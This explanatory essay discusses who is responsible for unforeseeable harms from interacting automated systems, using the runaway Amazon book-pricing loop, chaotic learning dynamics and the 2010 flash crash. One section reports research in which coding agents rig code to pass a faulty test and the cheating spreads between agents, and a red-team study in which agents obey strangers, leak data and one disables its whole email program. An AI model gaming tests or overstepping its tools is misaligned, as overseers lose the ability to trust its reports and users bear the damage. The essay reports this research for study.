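# Who answers for harms from AI interactions that no party could predict

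## Harm that arises between systems, and what it means to answer for it

Two automated systems can each work as their owners intended and still together cause a harm that neither owner foresaw. Moral philosophy and tort law, the law on when one private party must compensate another for a loss, both address who is responsible for such a harm and who should pay for it. These questions arose with pricing and trading programs years before firms began to deploy AI agents, and one early case is simple enough to work out on paper.

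In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory at Berkeley went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology. Amazon listed fifteen used copies, the cheapest at $35.54, and two new copies, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he kept reloading the page and found that the two sellers of new copies, profnath and bordeebook, were both using programs to set their prices. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

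Both rules make commercial sense. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy in stock and wanted to charge slightly less than any other seller. He guessed that bordeebook, which asked more for the same book, had no copy and was relying on its long record of good ratings to attract a buyer. It would then have to buy the book from another seller, so it needed a margin.

One full round of the two rules multiplies the price by

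0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

so the price grows by nearly 27 per cent a round and doubles about every three rounds. Suppose the climb began at $50. After *n* rounds the price is 50 × 1.2684ⁿ dollars, which is about $540 after ten rounds, $5,800 after twenty and $63,000 after thirty. It reaches $23 million when *n* = ln(460,000) / ln(1.2684) ≈ 54.8, so the fifty-fifth round takes it past that mark. At one round a day that is about eight weeks. The $50 is a supposition, but the growth rate fits the record very closely: with the unrounded factor, eight rounds from one price that Eisen wrote down, $3,536,675.57, come to within $50 of the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

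Neither pricing rule would have made the price climb on its own. If a rival held its price at $50, profnath's program would move once, to $49.92, and Bordeebook's would move once, to $63.53. Two programs that both followed profnath's rule would have slowly lowered the price. As Eisen noted, the price climbs because the product of the two factors is greater than 1. That product can't be worked out from one factor alone. Given profnath's factor of 0.9983, any mark-up above about 0.17 per cent would have started a climb, though a smaller mark-up than Bordeebook's would have made it slower.

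An *emergent interaction* is behaviour that two or more systems show together, that none of them shows alone, and that no owner designed. The definition excludes harm from a bug in one program, however far other programs spread the error, because that harm has an ordinary source. It also excludes price-fixing by two sellers who tell their programs to do it, because the sellers designed the result. Harm from an emergent interaction cannot be traced to a single fault or plan like these. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe this as "diffuse causation" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government. The harm results from many individually reasonable actions, and no single step decides it.

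Each bookseller's rule was a single multiplication, but programs that plan and adapt can produce a similar result without a fixed rule. Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, count feedback loops between mutually adapting systems among the main dangers of putting many AI systems together. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, produced such loops in simulation, using agents built on large generative models like those behind chatbots. Seller agents with no explicit channel for coordinating drifted into keeping prices high, though nobody had instructed them to. Warnings against collusion often failed to stop them when the market's rules did not enforce the ban.

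It is less clear how much of this happens outside the laboratory. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of firms in mid-2026 and found that they rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, and that their customer-facing agents mostly did narrow jobs under tight limits. However, consumers' own agents were starting to use those services, and in these interactions neither the firm nor the consumer chooses which system its agent will meet.

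### The parties

Several kinds of party recur in these cases. The *developer* makes the software. The *deployer* uses it, as profnath and bordeebook did here. Other firms may have developed their software. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that Amazon sellers can set such rules in third-party software. The *platform operator* runs the place where the systems meet. That was Amazon, which showed each seller's price to the other and put the result on its page. A *counterparty* is the other party to an interaction. Each bookseller was the other's counterparty in this loose sense, though nothing suggests that they had a contract or had ever been in touch.

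An *outside victim* is a party that deployed none of the systems but still bears a loss. The fly book's pricing harmed hardly anyone, and Eisen mentions no sale at those prices. But if a library's insurer had valued the library's copy at the listed price and raised the premium, the library would have been an outside victim. It could have complained to two booksellers, one or two software firms and Amazon.

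One firm may have several of these roles. Eisen points out that Amazon itself prices goods by algorithm on a large scale, so it is also a deployer on its own platform. Several firms may also share one role. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a market in which one company supplies the underlying model, another builds an agent on it, and an established software platform may offer such agents inside its existing product.

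Srinivasan, writing in 2026 on the website of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, describes the shorter chain that most legal thinking about AI assumes: a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it, a user directs it, and one or more of the three are liable. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, fits this model. It stops a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the statute does not specify which company loses this defence when three companies' systems interact. Its wording seems to deny the defence to all three, but that still leaves open who pays what.

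*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) accepts that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but argues that it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. No legal system treats it as a person, and it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. On this view, only a person or an institution can deserve blame, owe an explanation or have to pay, though there may be no one who does.

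### What "responsible" can mean

Porter and colleagues slightly adapt a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart to distinguish five senses of "responsible". Being responsible for a harm can mean having *caused* it. It can mean being *blameworthy*, or deserving blame for a wrong done without excuse. It can mean being *answerable*, so that others may properly ask one to explain, apologise or make amends, whether or not one was at fault. It can mean being *liable*, or having a legal duty to pay for the loss. It can also mean having a *duty in advance*, as a lifeguard is responsible for swimmers even when nobody drowns.

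The person who causes a harm, the person to blame, the person with a duty to prevent it, the person who should explain it and the person who pays can all be different, though some of these roles may overlap. For example, a dog-walker in a Los Angeles park is holding a client's dog, which has never bitten anyone, on a short lead. A three-year-old, whose father is reading his phone, runs up and pulls the dog's tail, and the dog spins round and bites a jogger. The child caused the bite but is too young to blame, so if anyone deserves blame it is the father, who was supposed to be watching. The walker had a duty to control the dog and did what could be asked of him. The jogger also turns to him for an explanation, and although he has a good one, it would be wrong of him to walk away without giving it. The dog's owner, who is at work across town, has to pay. California's Civil Code, which the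 Los Angeles County Department of Public Health reproduces, makes the owner liable for a bite in a public place even if the dog had never been vicious and the owner had no reason to expect it.

The walker owes an answer even though he has done nothing wrong. Duff (2009), in *Legal and Moral Responsibility*, also separates owing an answer from being to blame, using the example of a driver who tells a neighbour that he has just run into the neighbour's parked car. The neighbour should not blame him yet, because the driver may have swerved to miss a child, or the steering may have failed on a car he maintained well. But the neighbour can expect to hear how it happened, and can fairly criticise the driver if he refuses to say.

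People who conflate the different senses of responsibility tend to blame whoever was closest to the harm. Porter and colleagues cite the Uber test vehicle that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, and her part in the causal chain was the easiest to see. She alone carried criminal liability, despite well-documented engineering failures upstream.

Causing is the weakest of the five senses. Porter and colleagues count as a cause any necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. On that test, both booksellers caused the $23 million price, because each rule was necessary to the pair, and Amazon's display of prices was a cause too. The absent owner was also a cause of the bite, because it would not have happened without her dog. Nearly everyone who takes part in an emergent interaction will pass this test. On Porter and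 colleagues' account, causation is necessary for both liability and moral responsibility but never enough for either, so some further test has to identify who is responsible.

### Control and knowledge

Most philosophers add two conditions for blame. The *control condition* requires that the person could have influenced whether the harm happened. The *knowledge condition* requires that the person knew, or should have known, that it might happen. Duff illustrates both with a guest who knocks over a Ming vase. The guest lacked control if a child ran down the hall and knocked him into it. He lacked knowledge if somebody had just put the vase behind a door he opened. In both cases he broke the vase but is not to blame.

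It matters a lot here whether someone should have known about the danger. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example in which John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he seems to have an excuse. But if he also ignored a conspicuous warning sign above it, most philosophers would say the excuse fails, or at least weakens, because he is to blame for his ignorance.

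Either bookseller had the control to stop the climb on any day, and on 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. They had weeks to act, compared with minutes in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when automated trading played a part in a very fast fall in US market prices. Their knowledge is harder to judge. A seller who knew only its own factor could not have worked out the joint result. But Eisen remarks that neither program had a sanity check on its prices, and a $500 ceiling would have ended a climb from $50 by the tenth round, even if neither seller knew the other's rule. It can be argued either way whether leaving out the ceiling is like ignoring the sign above the button.

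Not every sense of "responsible" requires control and foresight. A person can cause a harm without either, and the literature is divided on whether someone must have both to be answerable for it. Porter and colleagues require both control and reasonable foresight before an outcome is morally attributable to someone, and they think it is reasonable to ask for that person's reasons because the outcome is attributable to them. Duff holds that people must answer even for harms they cause by blameless accident, and that showing one's lack of fault is already a way of answering. He exempts a driver left unconscious by an unforeseeable fit, because that driver did not act at all. When a harm is unforeseeable, this disagreement determines whether anyone owes the victim even an explanation.

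Liability has its own rules, and two matter most here. *Negligence* is liability for failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. *Strict liability* is liability for causing a harm, even after taking all reasonable care. The dog's owner in Los Angeles is subject to a strict liability rule.

Suppose two deployers each took proper care, but their systems together harmed an outsider in a way that nobody, including the developers and the platform operator, could have foreseen. All of these parties helped cause the harm. The knowledge condition seems to clear them all of blame, and some philosophers find a *responsibility gap* here, where some responsibility for a harm seems due although no one meets the conditions for bearing it. But blame is only one of the five senses of responsibility. Which of the five still applies in this case, and to whom?

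## What it means that no party could predict the harm

A drug wholesaler keeps about 520 boxes of an antibiotic in stock, taking in 100 a week and selling 50 to each of two pharmacy chains. The first chain's ordering program buys an extra 100 boxes if the displayed stock drops below 500. The second chain's program buys an extra 400 if the displayed stock drops below 400. One morning a forklift crushes 30 boxes. The stock falls to 490, so the first program buys 100 boxes. That lowers the stock to 390, so the second program buys everything that is left. That afternoon a clinic orders one box, but the wholesaler has none. The stock would have stopped at 390 if only the first program had been running, and at 490 if only the second had.

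Both chains say nobody could have predicted the shortage. They could mean any of five things, some of which are much better excuses than others.

People who say that no party could predict a harm may mean only that no party *did* predict it. That alone does not excuse the parties, because they may never have considered whether it could happen.

People who say that no party could predict a harm may mean that nobody could have foreseen it *with reasonable care*. This is the claim that matters for the knowledge condition, and it depends on how much effort it would have taken to find out. If one phone call to the wholesaler would have revealed the other chain's trigger, the claim is weak.

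The parties may admit that this kind of shortage was foreseeable but say that its details were not. Anyone in the trade knows that customers who buy more when stock is low can empty a warehouse, but nobody could have predicted the day it would happen or which forklift and clinic would be involved.

They may mean that no one could predict the result without running the systems together. That is false here, since two subtractions are enough to predict it, but it might be true of fifty chains whose programs all react to one another's orders.

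Or they may mean that nobody could have predicted the result in detail, even with access to both programs, because differences too small to measure would have changed it.

One harm can fit several of these five grades, so they do not form a single scale. A harm can be foreseeable in kind but unpredictable in detail, just as people in Florida expect hurricanes though no forecaster can give the dates of next year's.

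### What each firm keeps from the other

Each chain knew its own trigger but not the other's, and the shortage depended on both. If the second chain's trigger had been 380 instead of 400, the clinic would have had its box. The first chain therefore couldn't have learned whether its program was dangerous by studying that program alone, though anyone with both programs could easily have worked out the shortage. The two booksellers were in the same position, since neither knew the other's factor.

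Firms have ordinary reasons to keep such rules secret. A rival who knew the second chain's trigger could set it off on purpose, and competitors who show each other their pricing rules may break competition law. But this secrecy is a choice, and people can change it. The chains could have given both programs to the wholesaler, or to an outside tester who promised confidentiality. Each chain could also have asked the other one narrow question, such as whether its program limited the size of an order.

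A firm in this position can truthfully say only that it could not have known without asking. It may still have been able to prevent the harm without knowing. A limit of 150 extra boxes a day in the second chain's program would have been enough, as a price ceiling would have been for the fly book, and would have left 240 boxes on the shelf.

### Outcomes with no shortcut

Other results are hard to predict even when nobody hides anything. In *Weak Emergence* (1997), the philosopher Mark Bedau calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the system's rules and starting conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step.

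Bedau's main illustration is John Conway's Game of Life, which runs on a grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three. The R-pentomino, a starting pattern of five live cells, keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles. The rules determine every step, but nobody has a formula that gives the final pattern directly, so one has to run the game to find it.

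By contrast, one line of algebra gives the fly book's price after thirty rounds, so the booksellers' loop was an emergent interaction but not a weakly emergent one. We can't always tell whether a system is weakly emergent, because showing that no shortcut exists is hard, and often we know only that nobody has found one.

A party to a weakly emergent harm can claim only that predicting it required a trial run with the other party's system, or a good copy of it, not that prediction was impossible. Whether the party should have arranged a trial depends on its cost, how bad the harm might have been, and whether anyone had access to both systems.

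### Chaos between two learners

A trial run is a good forecast only if small differences between the trial and the real thing stay small. When programs keep adjusting to each other, that can fail even in a children's game, as Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002), in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, showed for rock-paper-scissors. Their two players repeat the game and learn from experience. Each plays a move more often if it scores above that player's own average, and less often if it scores below. For the first player the rule is

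dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay]

Here *xᵢ* is how often the player uses move *i*, *y* is the opponent's current mix of moves, and the matrix *A* lists the payoffs. The term (*Ay*)*ᵢ* is the payoff of move *i* against that mix, and *x*·*Ay* is the player's average payoff. The second player follows a matching rule. Mathematicians call this the replicator equation, and it has no randomness.

Sato and colleagues changed the game so that a tie gives one player a small gain, ε, and the other an equal loss. When ε is zero, the players' habits cycle regularly. When ε is 0.25, the result depends on where the players start. In one set of runs, the first player began by playing rock half the time, paper between 1 and 5 per cent of the time, and scissors the rest. When paper began at 1, 2 or 3 per cent, the learning was chaotic, meaning that tiny differences in the starting point grew into large differences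 in how the players behaved. At 4 or 5 per cent, it was regular. Regular and chaotic starting points are so finely mixed that, according to Sato and colleagues, it is impossible to tell beforehand which behaviour an arbitrary starting point will produce.

This chaos does little damage. Over time each player earns the same average as it would by choosing moves at random, though its earnings vary more. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a worse case, in which the agents' interests are closely aligned but chaotic learning leaves them permanently miscoordinated, and they waste shared resources.

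Rock-paper-scissors might be an oddity, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, randomly generated two-player games with fifty possible moves per player. In some games, both players settled on fixed habits, but in many others their habits kept cycling or changing chaotically. In the most irregular runs, the probability of a move could stay as low as 10⁻⁷² for a long time before the player suddenly began using it often. A tester who watched only during that time would have concluded that the player had abandoned the move. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, found that the range of conditions under which learning settles down shrinks to zero as the number of players grows.

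But Galla and Farmer also found that they could predict when learning is likely to settle. It tends to settle when one player's gain is the other's loss and both forget quickly, and tends not to when their payoffs are unrelated and their memories are long. They mapped these conditions, so someone who knows roughly where a new game falls on the map can say in advance which outcome to expect.

*Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that, with the right table of payoffs, the replicator equation, a standard model of learning in games, can imitate essentially any smoothly changing system, to any accuracy and for any length of time. One example in the paper is a game with eleven moves that reproduces the Lorenz system, the three equations behind the phrase "butterfly effect". The learning in that game also meets a common standard of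 good performance called *no regret*, which means that in the long run it does as well on average as the best single move would have done in hindsight. So a deployer could check that its program meets this standard without learning anything about how the program will behave from day to day.

### How far ahead anyone can see

In a chaotic system a small error grows, on average, by a constant factor per unit of time. If the error at the start is δ₀, the error after time *t* is about δ₀e^(λt), where λ (the *Lyapunov exponent*) measures how fast nearby paths separate. The forecast is useless once the error passes some tolerance Δ. Setting the two equal and solving for time gives the prediction horizon:

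T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

Because the horizon depends on the logarithm of δ₀, even much better measurement extends it only modestly. Measuring the starting state 1,000 times more accurately reduces δ₀ by a factor of 1,000 and lengthens the horizon by ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ. A further thousandfold improvement adds only another 6.9/λ.

The largest λ that Sato and colleagues report for rock-paper-scissors is about 0.062 per unit of the model's time. If a forecaster knows the starting habits to within a tenth of a percentage point and wants to predict how often a player will use rock to within ten points, the horizon is ln(100)/0.062, or about 74 units. With measurements 1,000 times better, it is about 186. These figures are rough because λ is an average and the formula holds only while the error is small. The fly book's price, by contrast, grew exponentially but wasn't chaotic. Someone who guessed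 its starting price 1 per cent too high would still have been just 1 per cent too high eight weeks later.

The formula assumes some initial error. If two programs run on a sealed computer, an engineer can copy both, including their memory, and the copy will repeat the original exactly, even if the system is chaotic. But deployed systems take in orders, prices and messages from third parties, and a message that arrives a millisecond late can introduce a small difference that grows. Having both programs may therefore not be enough to predict what they will do.

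An engineer with both programs can still run them together a thousand times from slightly different starts, as weather forecasters do with their models. No single run would predict what will happen on a given day, but if forty of the thousand end in a shortage, the engineer learns roughly how likely shortages are.

### What interacting AI agents have done

The game models describe simple learning rules, which differ greatly from agents built on language models. Recent experiments with such agents, and with trading algorithms, better indicate which grade of unpredictability their deployers face.

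In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on six frontier models. The agents got programming problems with one faulty test that correct code always failed. Vaid instructed them to report any task they could not complete and not to rig their code to pass. When agents on one OpenAI model worked alone, 7 per cent rigged their code anyway. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file of their teammates' earlier work, in which an automatic check had marked each piece as accepted or rejected. Of the agents who saw a rigged solution marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

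Cheating also spread without any marks of approval. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. In the first round after the planted cheat, 11 per cent of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest.

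A deployer who tested its agent alone would have missed nearly all of this. It might also have missed the effect of its own instructions. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted seems harmless, but it led 30 out of 68 to cheat. The result also depends on which model the other party chooses. One accepted cheat in the file raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 per cent for another OpenAI model, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

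A few agents cheated alone, so only the spread of cheating is new behaviour that needs a group. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming tasks with a faulty test. When the agents in the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. The experiments therefore don't establish how often such a chain of cheating would start in ordinary use. They do show that anyone who runs the agents together and looks for the spread can easily find it.

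*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-week test in which twenty invited researchers tried to break six AI agents. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. In the eleven case studies that resulted, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, gave away sensitive information, got stuck in loops that used up resources, and passed unsafe practices to one another. One agent had no tool for deleting an email that it was supposed to keep confidential, so it disabled its whole email program.

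These cases are evidence that such failures can happen, but little evidence of how often they do, because the researchers were attacking the agents and people prompted most of what the agents did. Still, the researchers found the failures with only six agents in two weeks. If a firm deploys similar agents with similar access and runs no such trial, it is therefore harder for the firm to argue that reasonable care would have revealed nothing.

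Trading algorithms can cause harm while working well for their owners. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates a market in which several speculators with private information trade by reinforcement learning, a method that favors actions that were profitable before. The algorithms learned to trade less aggressively against one another and so made higher profits than they would have under competition, without any agreement, communication or intent. Prices then carried less information and the market became less liquid, so other investors found it harder to trade without moving the price.

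In a summary for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein (2026) explains that this happened in two ways. When the market had little random noise, the algorithms learned *price-trigger strategies*, in which each held back as long as prices suggested that the others were holding back, and traded aggressively otherwise. Goldstein calls this "artificial intelligence". When there was a lot of noise, the algorithms dropped aggressive strategies too readily because they learned in a biased way, which Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". An owner could not have told from the profits which of the two had happened.

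*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025), by the same three economists, studies algorithms that plan ahead. Speculators of this kind can buy together until they create a bubble, then sell together and cause a sudden fall like a crash. Goldstein says that systems of several learning algorithms are hard to analyze theoretically and that good market data are scarce, so the practical way to study them is to simulate them. This is close to Bedau's idea of a result that one can get only by running the system. A regulator or an exchange can therefore get such a result if it has the algorithms or similar ones.

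### Whether "even in principle" is ever true

People sometimes say that nobody could have predicted a harm "even in principle". The best mathematical support for this is a second proof by Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022), that the replicator equation can imitate any computer program if given the right payoffs. Mathematicians have known since the 1930s that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. So no general method can decide, for every game, whether the players' learning will ever reach a given state.

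The proof supports a narrower claim than it seems to. It applies to some games, not all, and guarantees only that one exists with at most about 10¹⁷ moves, though a much smaller one may be enough. It also treats learning as continuous, while real programs learn in steps, a case Andrade and colleagues leave open. Above all, it concerns whether something will *ever* happen, whereas any harm that brings someone to court happened after a finite time. To find out whether two programs will empty the warehouse by Friday, one can run copies of them up to Friday. The proof does count against a general test to certify that systems will never do harm. Even so, a particular pair can be easy to certify. For example, a program with a limit of 150 boxes will never order 400.

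Chaos can make the time, size and path of a harm unpredictable even in principle, because no one could forecast them beyond a certain horizon with any measurements that people could really make. The kind of harm may still have been obvious. In Galla and Farmer's games, nobody can say which move a player will favour at step 10,000, but anyone with their map can say that play is likely to stay turbulent. The kind of harm usually matters more for responsibility, because a careful person can often guard against a danger without knowing when it will come. Courts, too, mostly ask whether the general type of harm was foreseeable.

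Whether a harm was foreseeable then depends a lot on how broadly one describes the kind of harm. Every harm is foreseeable if the description is as broad as "Something may go wrong when automated systems meet", and almost none is if it is as narrow as "A crushed pallet will set off a 100-box order, which will set off a 400-box order". One sensible test is whether a careful person would have known from the description what to do. "Programs that buy more when stock is low may empty the warehouse" passes because it suggests limiting orders.

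The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that a harm can be unpredictable even when it is described fairly broadly. His *Normal Accidents* (1984) grew out of a study of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Closed valves blocked the emergency supply of cooling water, another valve stuck open, and a light on the control panel suggested that that valve had shut. Each fault was ordinary, but nobody had planned for the combination. Perrow argued that systems that are both *complex* and *tightly coupled* will have such accidents sooner or later, though nobody can say which ones. A system is complex if its parts affect one another in ways that nobody designed or can easily see, and tightly coupled if one step follows another quickly, with no slack in which to stop. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, though they may still be rare.

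Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers who studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control replied that some complex and tightly coupled organisations run for years with very few serious accidents. The claim that an accident will happen "sooner or later" is also hard to refute and gives no rate that an insurer or a judge could use. But Perrow's two properties point to precautions that work against accidents nobody has imagined. If the second pharmacy program had waited an hour before placing an unusually large order, a person could have looked at it. The booksellers' loop was loosely coupled in this sense, because its owners had weeks to notice the price.

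What is foreseeable in kind also changes with experience. Before the spring of 2011, a small bookseller could fairly say it had never heard of two pricing programs driving each other's prices into the millions. After newspapers covered the fly book, a seller who left out a price ceiling had a weaker excuse, and a firm that sold pricing software had hardly any. Vaid's experiments now weaken the same excuse for harms from teams of coding agents with a shared record. The excuse weakens only when the news reaches the people concerned, and it reaches a large software firm sooner than a shop with one employee.

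The excuse that no one could have predicted the harm is therefore strongest the first time that kind of harm occurs, which is hard on whoever suffers it. If the antibiotic runs out again next year in the same way, the clinic can cite the earlier shortage as evidence that the harm was predictable. The first time, it could cite only what a trial run might have found and what people already knew about warehouses.

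## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and other trading cases: what happened and who bore the loss

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a US fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts. Within 15 minutes, the Dow Jones share index had dropped by about 1,000 points. Some people sold shares in large companies for one cent each before prices mostly recovered soon after 3 p.m.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, investigated the crash together. Their staff published a joint report on 30 September 2010, listed on the CFTC's website as *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The other main study, *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), draws on confidential exchange records that identify the trading account behind every trade. The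 two are not fully independent, because all four economists who wrote the study had worked for the CFTC and the joint report drew on their early analysis.

### From 2:32 to 3:08

The fund manager, later named as Waddell & Reed, was selling about $4.1 billion of E-minis, which are futures contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It owned a lot of shares and wanted to limit its losses if they kept falling. It used a program that aimed each minute to sell 9 per cent of the number of contracts the whole market had traded in the minute before, regardless of the price or how long the sale took. According to the joint report, the firm had sold a similar amount within the previous year, using people as well as programs that took account of the price. The first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell in that earlier sale, compared with about 20 minutes in this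 one.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and try never to hold much. Kirilenko and colleagues count 16 such accounts among the 15,422 that traded E-minis that day. These traders built up about 3,300 contracts and then, between 2:41 and 2:44, sold about 2,000 of them aggressively, according to the joint report's figures as given in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, from the trade publication FOW. Other buyers were arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets. They bought the futures and sold either the matching shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index. This spread the fall from the futures market in Chicago to the share market in New York.

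Few long-term buyers were left, so the high-frequency traders increasingly sold to one another. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all E-mini trading, but their combined holdings changed by only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues call this the "hot potato" effect. Waddell & Reed's program counted all these trades as volume, and more volume made it sell faster.

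By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. Traders were offering to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) then stopped trading for five seconds. In the later version of their paper (*Journal of Finance*, 2017), Kirilenko and colleagues explain that this safeguard acts when a cascade of waiting orders would push the price outside a fixed range, six index points for the E-mini. During the pause, traders can enter, change or withdraw orders, but no orders execute. The exchange then finds a new price by auction, as it does each morning. Buyers returned, and over the next 23 minutes the price rose 6.4 per cent.

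Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had started to recover. Small investors often leave a *stop-loss order* with their broker, an instruction to sell if a share drops to a certain price. The fall triggered many of these orders when most of the usual buyers had withdrawn. Some could be filled only at "stub quotes", absurd prices such as one cent, which dealers posted because the rules required them to quote something. In a second paper called *The Flash Crash*, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) report that shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, at one cent at 2:49 and at $39.51 by 2:50. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of 2:40.

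### How a 9 per cent rule can run away

When a program sells a fixed share of recent volume, its own sales count toward that volume, and so do any trades that other programs make in passing those contracts on. The rule is therefore less cautious than it seems, even though it sells little when the market is quiet. A simple model, with numbers that do not come from the day's records, illustrates what can follow.

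Let *s*ₜ be the number of contracts the program sells in minute *t*, and *V*₀ the number that others would have traded each minute anyway. Suppose each contract the program sells changes hands *k* times within the minute, counting the first sale. Then

sₜ₊₁ = 0.09 (V₀ + k sₜ)

Every contract sold this minute adds 0.09*k* contracts to next minute's sales. If *k* is below about 11.1, then 0.09*k* is less than 1 and the sales settle at 0.09*V*₀ / (1 − 0.09*k*). If *k* is higher, they grow every minute without limit, or in practice until the order runs out. With *V*₀ at 10,000 contracts a minute, an order for 75,000 would go like this:

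| Times each contract changes hands (*k*) | Sold in minute 1 | Sold in minute 5 | Sold in minute 10 | Order complete in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 989 | 989 | minute 76 |
| 5 | 900 | 1,606 | 1,636 | minute 47 |
| 10 | 900 | 3,686 | 5,862 | minute 16 |
| 12 | 900 | 5,280 | 13,038 | minute 11 |

The first minute is the same in every row, so someone watching the program start could not tell which row applied. The threshold at 11 also matters less in practice than it does in the algebra. With *k* at 10, the order is finished long before sales would level off, and nearly as fast as with *k* at 12. Even a seller who had known that *k* was safely below the threshold could have sold several times faster than it meant to.

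As with the two booksellers, the danger depends on the product of two numbers determined by different parties. Waddell & Reed knew the first, the 9 per cent. The second, *k*, depended on how dozens of other firms' programs would treat the contracts, and probably changed from minute to minute. Nobody has measured it. Kirilenko and colleagues calculate that total trading during the crash and recovery was 14 times the size of the sell order, but that total includes trades that would have happened anyway, so the ratio is not an estimate of *k*.

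The model explains a rush of sales better than a fall in price, because it contains neither prices nor buyers. By the time of the pause on 6 May, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, or roughly 2,600 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes or so, at more than 6,000 a minute, while the price was rising. Fast selling alone therefore cannot have caused the fall, and the lack of buyers before 2:45 mattered at least as much.

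### The dispute over the cause

The joint report began its account with the large sale, and the exchange objected the next day. In a statement, CME Group (2010) said the sale was a legitimate hedge that made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume, and less than 9 per cent of the volume while it was going on. It added that sentiment had already turned before the sale began and that its own markets had "functioned properly". Waddell & Reed, in a reply reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, also maintained that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily.

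The second percentage is weak evidence. The firm had set its program to sell 9 per cent of the volume, so it would have sold about that share whether the market was calm or collapsing. Volume is also misleading when high-frequency traders are passing the same contracts back and forth. A more informative comparison is with what long-term investors sold and did not buy back. In Kirilenko and colleagues' figures, long-term sellers as a group sold 83,599 more contracts than they bought during the 13-minute fall, and long-term buyers took up only 49,665. The program's 35,000 contracts were about two-fifths of the first figure and slightly more than the gap between the two. The sale was large by this measure, though other long-term sellers together sold more.

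The critics also disagree about how the program sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the program placed no orders designed to execute immediately and only waited for buyers, which would have put less pressure on the price. The economists Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who had the selling firm's trading data, found that about half the program's orders were designed to execute immediately. Others in the industry suspected a different seller. Euromoney's *Securities trading* asks why the regulators never mentioned whoever sold some 3,000 contracts in a burst that broke through the waiting offers to buy.

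Many people blamed the high-frequency traders. In the 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that these traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. The economists found that, on ordinary days, the traders make money by taking the last contracts on offer at one price just before the price moves. This hardly matters in a calm market, but when prices are falling it speeds up the fall and makes slower market makers less willing to stay. In the published version, the economists stress that the high-frequency traders' pattern of buying and selling did not change significantly while prices fell, but the slower market makers' did.

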